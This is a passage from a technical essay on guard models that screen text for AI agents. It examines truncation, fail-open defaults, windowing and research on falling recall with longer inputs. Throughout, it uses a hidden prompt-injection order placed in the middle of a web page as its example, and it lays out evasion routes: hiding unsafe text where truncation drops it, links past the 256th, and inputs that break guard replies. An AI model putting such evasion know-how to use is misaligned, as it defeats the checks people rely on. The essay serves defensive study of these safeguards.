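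| Google Model Armor, prompt-injection filter | 65,536 tokens (about 262,000 characters) | Reports a match if it finds one, otherwise reports a skipped check |
| Google Model Armor, files | 4 MB | Skips the scan |

The Azure limits come from Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, which advises developers using the service's general text analysis to split longer texts. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* says that input over the limit produces an error. TrueFoundry's gateway documentation, *Azure Prompt Shield*, also says that longer prompts fail unless they are split.

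When the gate returns an error, the program can at least detect that something went wrong. But if the gate fails open and doesn't split the text, every prompt over 10,000 characters goes through unchecked.

Amazon limits how much text its guardrail can process per second. *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs*, an AWS guide republished by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, gives the default limit as 25 text units per second, where a unit is about 1,000 characters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reports an increase to 200 units per second in two US regions. The 40-unit holiday page exceeds the old quota but not the new one, so the same gate could fail on it in one region and work in another.

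LiteLLM contributor giulio-leone reported in *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429* that Bedrock returns error 429 when a text exceeds 25,000 characters. This is the standard code for too many requests, and the usual remedy is to wait and try again. But if a single text exceeds the quota, the retry should fail too.

The sample code in the AWS guide cuts texts over 25,000 characters into pieces of up to 12,000, checks them in turn and stops at the first one the service blocks. The pieces don't overlap, and the guide warns that a critical passage could span two of them.

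Google has changed both the limit and how it handles text that exceeds it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list a limit of 2,000 tokens for all filters in May 2025, 10,000 for the injection filter two months later, and 65,536 since 25 August 2026. The holiday page would have been five times as long as the first limit allowed and would have just fitted within the second.

When a text exceeds the current token limit, a Google Cloud filter that finds a match still returns `MATCH_FOUND`. If it finds nothing, it returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, with a message that the text exceeded the limit, instead of the usual `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. This design is sensible because one match is enough to flag a text, but a filter that has checked only part of the text can't rule out a match in the rest.

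The program still has to treat a skipped check differently from a clean one. TrueFoundry's *Google Model Armor* describes a gateway that blocks text when the result is `MATCH_FOUND`. If a program has only that rule, it lets text through when the check was skipped. STORM's gate has the same weakness, because it counts anything except "No" as approval.

Model Armor's check for malicious links scans only the first 256 links in a text. Google's token limits don't apply to this filter, and neither does the rule for reporting a check skipped because a text has too many tokens. So a page whose first malicious link is the 257th would presumably get the result `NO_MATCH_FOUND`.

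### Silent truncation

An older version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a check that dropped text without warning. It says that when a text exceeds a filter's limit, "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned". The injection filter's limit was then 2,000 tokens, so a program that sent the 10,000-token holiday page would have received an ordinary result.

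This is *silent truncation*: some component drops part of the text, and the gate still receives a well-formed verdict. It can happen just as easily in a developer's own code. A gate built on a small encoder might contain these lines:

```
1  tokens = tokenize(text, truncation=on, max_length=512)
2  score = guard_model(tokens)
3  if score > 0.5:  return "unsafe"
4  return "safe"
```

Line 1 is routine, because the model can't take more than 512 tokens. For the holiday page, the tokenizer returns 510 tokens of text and two special markers without raising an error. The model computes its score from about 5% of the page, and lines 3 and 4 then turn that valid score into a verdict on the whole page.

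A stricter parser would not help. Write $T$ for the truncation, $G$ for the guard model and $P$ for the parser, so that the verdict on a text $x$ is

$$V(x) = P(G(T(x)))$$

Let $x$ be the holiday page with the hidden order in the middle and $y$ the same page without the order. If truncation removes the middle, then $T(x) = T(y)$. The guard model receives the same input in both cases, so any reply it gives to one page could equally have been its reply to the other. The parser $P$ receives only that reply, so no rule in $P$ can tell the two pages apart.

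With a generative guard model, careless truncation may be easier to notice than careful truncation. Llama Guard 4's template puts the categories before the conversation and the output format instructions after it. If a model server cuts the end of an overlong prompt, it removes the format instructions, and the model may write a reply that the parser can't read. If the server cuts the beginning, it removes the categories, but the model can still answer "safe". If the program shortens only the inserted text, as the reference gate does, the template stays intact and the reply looks normal.

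To reveal silent truncation, a gate needs to record how much of the text the guard model read:

```
n_total = count(tokenize(text, truncation=off))
n_read  = number of text tokens the guard model received
log(n_total, n_read, verdict)
```

For the holiday page and the encoder above, the log would show 10,000 and 510. The second number should come from the last component that can drop text. If the program logs what it sent and the model server then shortens it, the log will show that the whole text was checked when only part of it was. The server's own count of input tokens is better evidence, once the program has subtracted the tokens in the policy and the rest of the template.

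When windows overlap, the gate should log which positions in the text received a verdict, because the total number of tokens processed could exceed the length of the page even if one window had failed. With F5's default settings, most tokens appear in two windows, so a gate would process nearly 20,000 tokens for a 10,000-token page.

Some services supply part of this record. The reply described in AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* includes the number of characters guarded and the total number of characters. A newer interface, described in AWS's *Using the API*, returns the number of text units that each check evaluated. In AWS's outline of the response, the result for sensitive information also has a `truncated` field, but the results for harmful content and prompt attacks do not. For those two checks, a program can compare the number of text units with its own estimate. The holiday page should come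 to about 40 units, and a much lower number would suggest that the check covered only part of the page.

The log also needs a separate entry for checks that never ran. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for language models, warns that Google's Vertex AI platform can skip Model Armor when it is unavailable and continue without it. A normal model response with no block signal therefore doesn't prove that the text was screened.

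## What calculation shows about the two choices

Suppose a gate's log shows that the guard model read 4,000 tokens of a 20,000-token text. How often an unsafe passage falls in the unread 16,000 tokens depends on where authors put such passages. If the position is random, a short passage falls there about 80% of the time.

### The chance that the excerpt contains the passage

Let the text have $n$ tokens, of which the program keeps the first $h$ and the last $t$, and let the unsafe passage be $m$ tokens long. The passage can start at any of $n-m+1$ positions. It lies wholly in the head if it starts at one of the first $h-m+1$ positions, and by the same reasoning $t-m+1$ positions put it wholly in the tail. If all positions are equally likely, the chance that the guard model sees the whole passage is

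$$v = \frac{(h-m+1)+(t-m+1)}{n-m+1} = \frac{h+t-2m+2}{n-m+1}$$

The formula holds if the head and tail don't overlap and each is at least $m$ tokens long.

The reference gate keeps the first and last 2,000 tokens of a text. For a 100-token passage in a 20,000-token text, $v$ is 3,802 / 19,901, or 19%. Another 15,901 starting positions (80%) place the passage entirely in the dropped middle. The remaining 198 (about 1%) leave part of it in the excerpt.

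When the passage is short, $v$ is close to $(h+t)/n$, the share of the text that the program keeps. That share is 38% for the 10,000-token holiday page and 4% for a 100,000-token document.

Keeping both ends has no advantage over keeping one if the unsafe passage is at a random position. A single block of 4,000 tokens from the beginning would contain the whole passage 19.6% of the time, slightly more than the two blocks do, because only one cut can split it. Head-and-tail sampling helps only if unsafe passages tend to be near the ends.

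To get from visibility to the gate's recall, suppose the guard model flags an excerpt with probability $r$ if it contains the passage and $f$ if it doesn't. Counting a partly visible passage as unseen, the gate's unsafe recall is

$$R = v\,r + (1-v)\,f$$

The imaginary gate used earlier to define the error rates had a recall $r$ of 80% and a false-alarm rate $f$ of 10%. With those values, $R$ is 23%. About a third of that is luck, because the guard model wrongly flags a harmless excerpt and the unread middle happens to contain something unsafe.

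Subtracting the false-alarm rate removes the luck:

$$R - f = v\,(r - f)$$

When the input includes the passage, the guard model flags unsafe texts 70 percentage points more often than safe ones. After truncation, the difference is 13 points. A better guard model would help little, because even a perfect one, with $r = 1$ and $f = 0$, would catch only the 19% of passages that reach it.

On the same numbers and with the false-alarm rate still at 10%, reading all 20,000 tokens catches more than reading the excerpt as long as the guard model's recall on the full text is above 23%. Recall falls as texts get longer, so a developer has to measure whether a given model's recall stays above 23% at that length.

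### Where the harm sits

Some texts are unsafe from beginning to end, such as a long manual for building a weapon. Any excerpt contains evidence, so truncation does little to hinder detection. Other texts fall in between, with several unsafe passages. If $k$ passages are at independent random positions, the chance that the excerpt contains at least one whole passage is $1-(1-v)^k$, where $v$ is the chance for a single passage. With $v$ at 19%, that is 65% for five passages and 88% for ten.

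*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a guard model that scores an assistant's response token by token. In its main training corpus, 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe responses (98%) are harmful from the first token, because models that comply with a harmful request tend to start answering immediately. Keeping only the beginning of such responses would keep some of the harmful text in nearly every case.

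The researchers generated these responses for training, so the 98% may not hold for real traffic. It also doesn't carry over to web pages, because an attacker chooses where to put the harmful text. Training on this corpus led a guard model to largely judge the user's prompt and ignore the response, so the researchers built a second corpus, in which 51% of the unsafe responses become harmful only after a safe opening.

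An author who knows that the program drops the middle can put the unsafe passage there. Then $v = 0$ and $R = f$, so the gate blocks that author's unsafe text as often as it blocks safe text. A test with randomly placed passages would still measure 23% recall, which overstates the gate's protection against this author.

Choosing the excerpt at random partly solves this problem. Suppose the program picks a random starting point and keeps the next 4,000 tokens, continuing from the beginning of the text if it reaches the end. A 100-token passage then has a 19.5% chance of falling wholly inside the excerpt, and the author can't lower that chance by choosing where to put it. The excerpt still misses all or part of the passage about four times in five.

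### What windows guarantee and what they cost

A gate that judges the text in windows has no unread middle. Suppose each window is $W$ tokens long and a new one starts every $S$ tokens, with the last window reaching the end of the text. Take the last window that starts at or before the beginning of a passage. The passage begins at most $S-1$ tokens into that window, so at least $W-S+1$ tokens of the window remain. Any passage of up to

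$$W - S + 1$$

tokens therefore lies whole in some window. A passage one token longer can fail to fit, if it starts just before the next window does.

With F5's half-overlapping 512-token windows, any passage of up to 257 tokens is certain to appear whole in at least one window. Without overlap, the stride $S$ equals the window length $W$, and only a single token is certain to appear whole. A 100-token passage at a random position would straddle a boundary about 19% of the time (99 chances in 512). This is much less serious than losing the passage to truncation, because one of the two windows still contains at least half of it. Overlap removes the problem for short passages, but the guard model must read about $W/S$ times as many tokens.

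More windows also mean more opportunities for a false alarm. If the gate blocks a text when any of its $N$ windows looks unsafe, and each window of a safe text has an independent false-alarm rate $f$, the rate for the whole text is

$$F = 1 - (1-f)^N$$

A text of 20,000 tokens fills 40 windows of 512 tokens. If the guard model flags 1% of safe windows ($f$), the gate would block 33% of safe texts of this length ($F$). If $f$ is 10%, as in the truncation example, $F$ is 98.5%. To keep $F$ at 1%, the guard model could flag only about one safe window in 4,000.

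If the guard model returns a score, the developer can raise the threshold, though this lowers recall in each window. The developer can also block only when at least two windows look unsafe. At $f = 1\%$ this lowers $F$ from 33% to 6%, but an unsafe passage that lies in only one window will usually get through.

HaloGuard 2.0 has a more extreme version of this problem because any token in a response can cause a false alarm. Lenin and colleagues note that an isolated spike can trigger a single threshold, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores can't catch a very short harmful response. They therefore treat a response as unsafe if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70. A gate that uses windows could similarly block text when one window scores very high or two neighboring windows score moderately high.

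The formula for $F$ probably overestimates false alarms, because it treats windows from one text as independent. These windows share an author, a subject and a vocabulary, and overlapping windows also share many tokens. A guard model that wrongly flags passages with drug names may flag half the windows in a pharmacology lecture and none in a cookbook. Suppose it flags half the windows in 2% of safe texts and none in the rest. The average rate per window is still 1%, but only about 2% of safe texts trigger an alarm, compared with 33% if windows were independent. When every window has a 1% rate, the chance that a safe text of 40 windows triggers an alarm can be anywhere from 1% to 40%, depending on how the windows are correlated.

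In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, the false alarm rate rose with text length, but far more slowly than it would have if windows were independent. Averaged over six guard models, the rate was 14% for texts that fit in one window and 35% for texts of 64 windows. With an independent 14% chance of a false alarm in each window, the rate for 64 windows would have been above 99.9%.

But dependence is only one possible reason. The researchers had removed any filler passage that a set of guard models flagged, so the windows they added to lengthen a text were unusually unlikely to cause alarms. Ordinary documents aren't filtered this way, so their false-alarm rate could be higher.

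### An unreadable reply as evidence

If the guard model's replies lack a verdict more often for unsafe texts than for safe ones, a reply without a verdict is evidence that the text is unsafe.

Take 100,000 texts, of which 1% are unsafe. Suppose the guard model gives unreadable replies to 20% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the safe ones. These rates are assumptions. Out of 1,000 unsafe texts, 200 produce unreadable replies, and out of 99,000 safe texts, 990 do. So 200 of the 1,190 texts with unreadable replies are unsafe:

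$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{unreadable}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.20}{0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 17\%$$

The failure has raised the probability that the text is unsafe from 1% to 17%. The text is still probably safe, but that doesn't settle what the program should do with it. Let $C_m$ be the cost of letting an unsafe text through and $C_b$ the cost of blocking a safe one. If $p$ is the probability that the text is unsafe, blocking has the lower expected cost when

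$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_b, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \frac{C_m}{C_b} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p$ at 17%, the right-hand side is 4.95. Blocking is worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a false block.

This threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If only 0.1% of texts are unsafe, it rises to about 50. If unreadable replies are equally common for safe and unsafe texts, an unreadable reply is no evidence of whether a text is safe, and the threshold is 99 at the original 1% base rate.

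The assumed direction is plausible, at least for refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a companion model that checks prompts, reports that language models were used to translate harmful training prompts and that their refusals had to be filtered out. One refusal in Swahili got past a filter that searched for English phrases and entered the pipeline with a "harmless" label. This case involves translation models and gives no rate for guard models, so it does not support the 20% figure.

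Suppose that when its reply is readable, the guard model has the same 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate as before. It then correctly flags 640 unsafe texts and wrongly flags 9,801 safe ones, so only 6% of the texts it calls unsafe are unsafe. Under these assumptions, an unreadable reply is stronger evidence of harm than the word "unsafe". A developer who blocks texts the model calls unsafe but allows those that get unreadable replies is inconsistent, unless the two kinds of mistake differ in how much harm they do. If the guard model raises few false alarms, the word "unsafe" is the stronger evidence.

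### The case for each default

The best argument for failing closed is that it removes the incentive to break the check. The calculation treated the 20% as fixed, but people who write unsafe text may be able to influence it, and experiments have found attack texts that make some guard models' replies unreadable. Breaking the check gets the text through a gate that fails open, while a gate that fails closed treats the text as if it had been caught.

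If every author of unsafe text managed to make the check's reply unreadable, a fail-open gate would catch none of the unsafe texts. Half of all unreadable replies would then come from unsafe texts, and blocking on them would be worthwhile once a miss did about as much harm as a false block.

Even without such authors, failing closed seems to have little downside in the example. Blocking unreadable replies instead of passing them raises the gate's unsafe recall from 64% to 84% and its false-alarm rate from 9.9% to 10.9%.

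*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a check meant to stop developers from leaking confidential data to coding agents. The check blocks the prompt after a timeout (10 seconds by default), an API error, a reply that doesn't parse or an unknown decision. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a leak is irreversible and a false alarm is an inconvenience. That is a good reason when the data are passwords or customer records, but it is less convincing for a long outage, when the inconvenience affects every developer at once.

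The best argument for failing open is based on such outages. When a server is down or someone has mistyped the guard model's name, the check fails for every text, regardless of content. The failure is then no evidence of harm, and the threshold is 99 instead of five. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an essay on running guard models in production, describes a night when the main model worked normally but every user request failed for forty minutes because the safety classifier in front of it had timed out. The essay gives no source for the incident, so it is best read as an illustration.

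A fail-closed gate makes the service depend on both the main model and the guard model. If the main model is available 99.9% of the time and the guard model 99%, and they fail independently, users can get an answer 98.9% of the time. Downtime in a 30-day month rises from 43 minutes to almost eight hours.

Blocking can also cause harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that withholding permissible information may keep people from recognizing a danger. The paper also proves that an exact guard over all possible outputs exists only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether an output is in the set. Policies that depend on an output's truth or effects are generally not decidable, so the people who set them must choose between blocking too much and passing too much. The paper calls for making that choice openly,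 which is hard to reconcile with a default buried in an exception handler.

Outsiders can abuse a gate that fails closed too, by making it block other people's text. An overload that looks like an ordinary outage may be deliberate, which weakens the case for failing open.

The incentive argument mostly applies when the text can cause the failure, and the availability argument when something else causes it. A program that records the cause of each failure can therefore block the text after a refusal or a malformed reply and follow another rule during a confirmed outage. Timeouts are harder to classify because either a very long text or a busy server can cause one.

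### Retrying and asking someone else

Instead of blocking or passing the text, the program can query the guard model again, as many already do. Weng and colleagues found code for handling errors or retrying in 38 of their 40 agent systems. The table shows what would happen to the 1,190 texts with unreadable replies in the example. A readable second reply again has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate.

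| Response to an unreadable reply | Unsafe texts passed (of 200) | Safe texts blocked (of 990) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass | 200 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 990 |
| Retry once, then block; failures are independent | 32 | 108 |
| Retry once, then block; every failure repeats | 0 | 990 |
| Retry once, then block; only failures on unsafe texts repeat | 0 | 108 |
| Ask a second model that always returns a verdict | 40 | 99 |

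If failures are independent, one retry releases 882 of the 990 safe texts that blocking would have held back, but it also lets through 32 unsafe texts. Retrying is therefore better than blocking at once if a miss is less than about 28 times as bad as a false block, and better than passing at once if a miss is more than about 0.6 times as bad. For most ratios between those limits, adding a retry matters much more than choosing between blocking and passing.

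Retrying also gives better evidence about whether a text is unsafe. If failures are independent, about 50 texts produce two unreadable replies in a row, and 40 of those texts are unsafe. Blocking texts that fail twice is easy to justify when 80% of them are unsafe.

The most favorable case in the table is plausible for some guard models. If a model refuses to answer because a text is harmful, it may well refuse again on a retry, while a reply to a harmless text that was missing a bracket may be readable the second time. Retrying would then separate the harmful texts from the harmless ones.

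Retries fail together when the cause of the first failure persists. This often happens because the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, is set to 0. The model then always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same unreadable reply, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Chen and colleagues ran their guard models at temperature 0.

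More randomness doesn't guarantee a different outcome. In tests by Weng and colleagues, in all five runs, JARVIS chose a tool that was not on its list of candidates. JARVIS was choosing a tool, not checking safety, but a safety gate that queries its model five times could also get the same error each time.

If the reply hits its length limit, the program should raise the limit before asking again. If the text is too long, the program should use smaller windows. Retrying won't help if the model name is mistyped. Immediate retries add traffic to an already overloaded service, so the agent system UFO waits longer after each failed attempt.

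A *second model* avoids faults specific to the first one. It doesn't help if both models use the same provider and that provider has an outage, or if the same faulty parser reads both replies. A small encoder is a good candidate because it always returns a score, but it may be less accurate on the texts that confused the larger model. The last row of the table assumes that it is no less accurate on those texts.

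Tianpan.co suggests falling back on a check that takes less compute, such as a pattern search or a smaller local classifier. The HaloGuard 1.0 pipeline similarly searches for known phrases, instead of accepting everything, when its multilingual refusal-detection model is unavailable. But a phrase search missed the Swahili refusal, so the fallback can fail in a way the developers had already seen.

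Human review could resolve most of the remaining cases. At two minutes per text, reviewing the 1,190 unreadable replies per 100,000 texts would take about 40 hours. If the program retries first and failures are independent, only 50 texts would need review, which would take less than two hours. But during an outage every text would need review, and 100,000 texts would take more than 3,300 hours. Review also causes a delay that may be acceptable for a forum post but not for an agent in the middle of a task.

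### A default for each action

How much damage a miss does depends on what the program does with the text. An injected instruction on the holiday page can do little if the agent only summarizes the page for the user, but it can do a lot if the agent can send messages. An unreadable reply with the same 17% chance of harm could therefore justify passing the page in the first program and blocking it in the second.

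Tianpan.co recommends setting the default separately for each route through a product, based on how much harm a missed block or a false outage would do. Weng and colleagues advise developers to set priorities by how the program uses a model's reply. All nine critical weaknesses they confirmed were in places where the reply determined what the program did next, supplied data to it or ran as code. Few developers seem to work this way yet. In 18 of the 23 systems where the researchers could compare the two, calls that steer or run something had no stronger protection than other calls.

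After a failed check, a program could also let the agent read the holiday page but withdraw its permission to send anything until a later check succeeds. The user would still get a summary, and the agent would have no tool for carrying out a hidden order to export the chat history. The summary could still be misleading, so this protects against harmful actions better than against harmful content.

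Blocking some actions is more dangerous than allowing them, as when a robot can't get approval to move out of a hospital doorway. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes that an operator sign a mission in advance, specifying which actions the robot may take and the level of approval required. It also measures safety, authorization and task completion separately, so that a system can't look secure merely because it stops the robot. A designer using such a scheme could approve a few emergency movements beforehand, such as stopping or clearing a doorway, and fail closed on everything else.

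## Experiments on detection as text grows longer

When a guard model reads the whole text, no passage is lost to shortening, but the model can still wrongly classify the text as safe. In the previous section's example, reading all of a 20,000-token text catches more than reading only its two ends if the guard model's recall at that length is above 23%. Chen and colleagues measured recall on texts of about that length, and it was below 23% for 8 of their 15 guard configurations.

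### Recall from 256 to 32,768 words

The researchers took short passages that 17 existing benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe, and inserted each into the filtered Wikipedia text. Some passages were users' prompts and others were models' responses. The finished texts came in eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768 (about 44,000 tokens). The passage was at the beginning, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. This gave 30,400 texts, 17,600 of them unsafe.

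The table gives unsafe recall in percent for six of the configurations and the average for all 15.

| Words in the text | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B ("controversial" counts as unsafe) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
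| Llama Guard 4-12B | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Average of 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 |

Average recall fell by 50 points, while the average false-alarm rate hardly moved, going from 13.3% to 12.0%. (The paper's text describes safe recall as falling by 1.3 points, but the figures in its table average to a rise of 1.3.)

Detection fell much faster in some models than in others as text grew longer. Llama Guard 3 lost 40 of its 66 points by 4,096 words, or about 5,500 tokens. Over the same range gpt-oss-safeguard lost less than three points, and most of its later loss came when the length doubled for the last time. But gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged about a fifth of safe texts at every length, whereas Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate fell from 8% to 2%. WildGuard would have looked like one of the better models in a test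 that stopped at 1,024 words.

Llama Guard 3 and 10 other configurations raised fewer false alarms on the longest texts than on the shortest, so they had become more likely to label any text safe. The other four raised more, mainly because the evaluators counted unparseable replies as errors. If a model has only become less likely to label text unsafe, a lower threshold for long texts could restore some recall. The experiment compared verdicts at fixed settings, so it doesn't show how much.

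The decline also occurs with filler other than Wikipedia text. In a smaller test with six guard models, recall fell from 69% to 27% when real chat conversations surrounded the passage, from 84% to 49% with program code, and from 72% to 39% with Chinese text. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) also reports that existing guard models perform worse on long responses.

### Dilution or length

Adding filler makes the text longer and the unsafe passage a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues ran a control that replaced the filler with copies of the unsafe passage. The text still grew to 32,768 words, but all of it was unsafe.

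Average recall then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% for neutral filler. (These averages apparently leave out the two settings that count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" as safe, since the other 13 configurations average exactly 76% and 25%.) Keeping the unsafe share at 100% made the drop 33 points smaller than the 51 points lost with filler, so length alone doesn't explain that loss. The paper attributes those 33 points, about two thirds of the loss, to dilution and the remaining 18 to length itself, for example to the limits of a model's context window.

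The estimate of two thirds for dilution is probably somewhat too high, because a text full of copies has unsafe words at its beginning and end, where guard models find them most easily, and gives the model many chances to detect the same thing. Still, among the texts with neutral filler, recall was also higher when the passage made up more of the text. For prompts, recall was 74% when the passage made up at least half of the words and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. For responses, recall was 84% and 34%.

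Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found dilution in three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They gave each model a numbered list of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. When they added harmless sentences to the same harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. Adding sentences also makes the list longer, so this result alone can't separate dilution from length. In another experiment, they held the length fixed, at values between 600 and 6,000 tokens, and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Recall rose with the share, which is more direct evidence for dilution.

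The models were fairly good at estimating how many sentences in a list were harmful, even when they picked the wrong ones. Picking the wrong sentences matters less for a gate than for a moderator who has to remove them individually, because a gate only has to detect whether any sentence is harmful.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents related to a user's request and adds them to the prompt. The researchers added five harmless Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the verdicts with and without the documents. Three Llama Guard models and two gpt-oss models changed their verdict on 11% of the requests on average. About 72% of the changes were from right to wrong, and the share of harmful requests classified as safe rose by 7.3 percentage points.

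Adding a single document caused most of the changes, and increasing the number to ten caused few more. She and colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. The result is also hard to explain by simple dilution, in which recall depends only on the request's share of the text. A 20-word request makes up about 10% of the text next to one 170-word document and about 1% next to ten, so the other nine documents should have lowered recall much further.

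The layout may explain this, because the researchers combined the documents and the request with a standard template, which presumably let a guard model identify the request. A passage in the middle of Wikipedia text isn't marked off in this way. Ten documents of this size also come to less than 2,000 words, a small part of the range that Chen and colleagues covered. Llama Guard 4 was the exception. It did worse as documents were added, and it is also one of the models that lost recall fastest in the table.

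### From attention to verdict

Before a guard model writes its verdict, it combines information from all the tokens it has read. It does this through *attention*, which gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If $s_j$ is the relevance score that the model computes for token $j$, the share of attention that goes to the unsafe passage $U$ is

$$A_U = \frac{\sum_{j \in U} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{\text{all } j} e^{s_j}}$$

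Each filler token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so the passage's share of attention falls as the text grows, even if the passage's own scores stay the same. Suppose each token of a 100-token passage gets 100 times the weight of a filler token. The passage then receives 98% of the attention with 200 tokens of filler, but only 20% with 40,000.

Chen and colleagues measured this share in six guard models just before each gave its verdict. The share fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, but not when copies of the passage filled the text.

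They then looked at the gap between the model's scores for the two possible verdicts:

$$m = \ell_{\text{unsafe}} - \ell_{\text{safe}}$$

A model answers "unsafe" when the gap $m$ is positive. On unsafe texts, the gap shrank in all six models as filler grew, and in several it dropped below zero, which changes the verdict to "safe". When the filler was copies of the passage, the gap didn't shrink systematically.

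Attention, score gap and recall could all fall with length without one causing another. The researchers therefore compared 48 combinations of model and length after statistically removing the effect of length. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and the score gap, and 0.83 between the score gap and recall. They say this is consistent with a causal chain but does not prove one.

Better evidence comes from changing what the model can attend to. On texts of 8,192 words or more, the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage and the fixed parts of the prompt. Recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the passage, recall fell to 24%. So shortening the input helped only when the unsafe passage stayed in it. (The 48% is several points higher than the same models' recall in the main test, perhaps because the researchers read the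 verdict from the models' scores here and not from their written replies.)

The researchers also changed the models' attention directly. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and the 5% that attended most to the unsafe passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all attention to it. For this test, they selected 5% of the heads by how consistently they favored the passage over filler. Multiplying those heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The increase was less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler, so weak attention in these heads explains only part of the lost recall.

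### Passages in the middle

At every length, average recall was higher for passages at the very beginning or end of the text than for passages at the three positions in between. For prompts, the difference grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. For responses, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points.

Detection is less reliable at the end of a text than at the beginning. In responses, recall was highest at the beginning at every length, and recall at the end was no longer higher than in the middle. In prompts, recall at the end was good up to 16,384 words but dropped from 55% to 31% at 32,768. Chen and colleagues suggest that guard models look for instructions at both ends of a user's message, but mainly check how an assistant's response begins. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that Llama 3 also detected harmful sentences best at the beginning of 1,500-token lists, and worst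 in the last third.

The difference in detection between the ends and the middle of the text also depends on the model. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the difference was 44 points for Nemotron's 4B reasoning model and 38 for GuardReasoner-8B. The paper classifies gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard as robust, while WildGuard and ShieldGemma caught almost nothing at any position.

A guard model that reads the full text is therefore least likely to catch an order in the middle, which is the part that head-and-tail sampling drops. Replacing sampling with a full read gives the model a chance to catch an order in the middle of the holiday page, but a smaller chance than if the order were in the first paragraph.

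The earlier formula for a gate's recall, where $v$ is the chance that the excerpt contains the whole passage, allows a rough comparison of the two methods. With the figures from the masking experiment it gives, in percent,

$$R = 70\,v + 24\,(1-v)$$

This exceeds the 48% for the full text only if $v$ is above about 52%. The shortest texts in that experiment had about 11,000 tokens, and the reference gate's two 2,000-token blocks would contain a randomly placed 100-token passage 35% of the time. Even with Chen and colleagues' positions, which put two in five passages at the ends, $v$ is only 40%. Detection on a real excerpt would also be worse than the formula suggests, because the guard model would have to find the passage among thousands of tokens of filler.

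On average, these six models catch more unsafe texts when they read the full text than when they read an excerpt, but this may not hold for every model. ShieldGemma-9B caught none of the unsafe texts at 16,384 words, so it could not catch fewer from excerpts that sometimes contained the unsafe passage.

### When part of the text is enough

Chen and colleagues built texts in which one passage holds all the evidence. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested prompts in which the harm is spread out and found that reading a small sample worked better than reading the whole prompt.

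kNNGuard is a guard that needs no training. It compares a text with 100 labelled examples, 50 allowed and 50 rejected, and scores it by the labels of the most similar ones. It makes the comparison in two ways. One branch uses the internal state of a language model that has read the whole text, taken at the last token. The other uses MiniLM, a small encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens.

Ronchetti measured both branches by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A guard that guesses at random scores 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a general shift in scores toward "safe" wouldn't lower it.

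On prompts from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 safety dataset, the branch that reads the full text averaged 0.74 for texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.55 for texts of more than 1,000. The encoder scored 0.79 on the long texts, although it received only their first 256 tokens.

Ronchetti then split the long prompts into chunks of 256 tokens and used the encoder to score the first, middle and last chunks. The respective results were 0.83, 0.83 and 0.81 in the runs with the language model Qwen3.5-4B, and 0.85, 0.88 and 0.85 in the runs with Gemma-4-E4B. Any of the three chunks would have worked as a sample, because the harmful topic was present throughout.

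Much of the language-model branch's loss came from a mismatch in length rather than from reading more text. All 100 reference examples were short, and a language model's internal state at the last token shifts as texts get longer, so long prompts looked unlike both groups of examples. Using long reference examples raised the branch's score from 0.55 to 0.72. Ronchetti attributes part of the remaining loss to dilution, since one set of numbers has to represent thousands of tokens.

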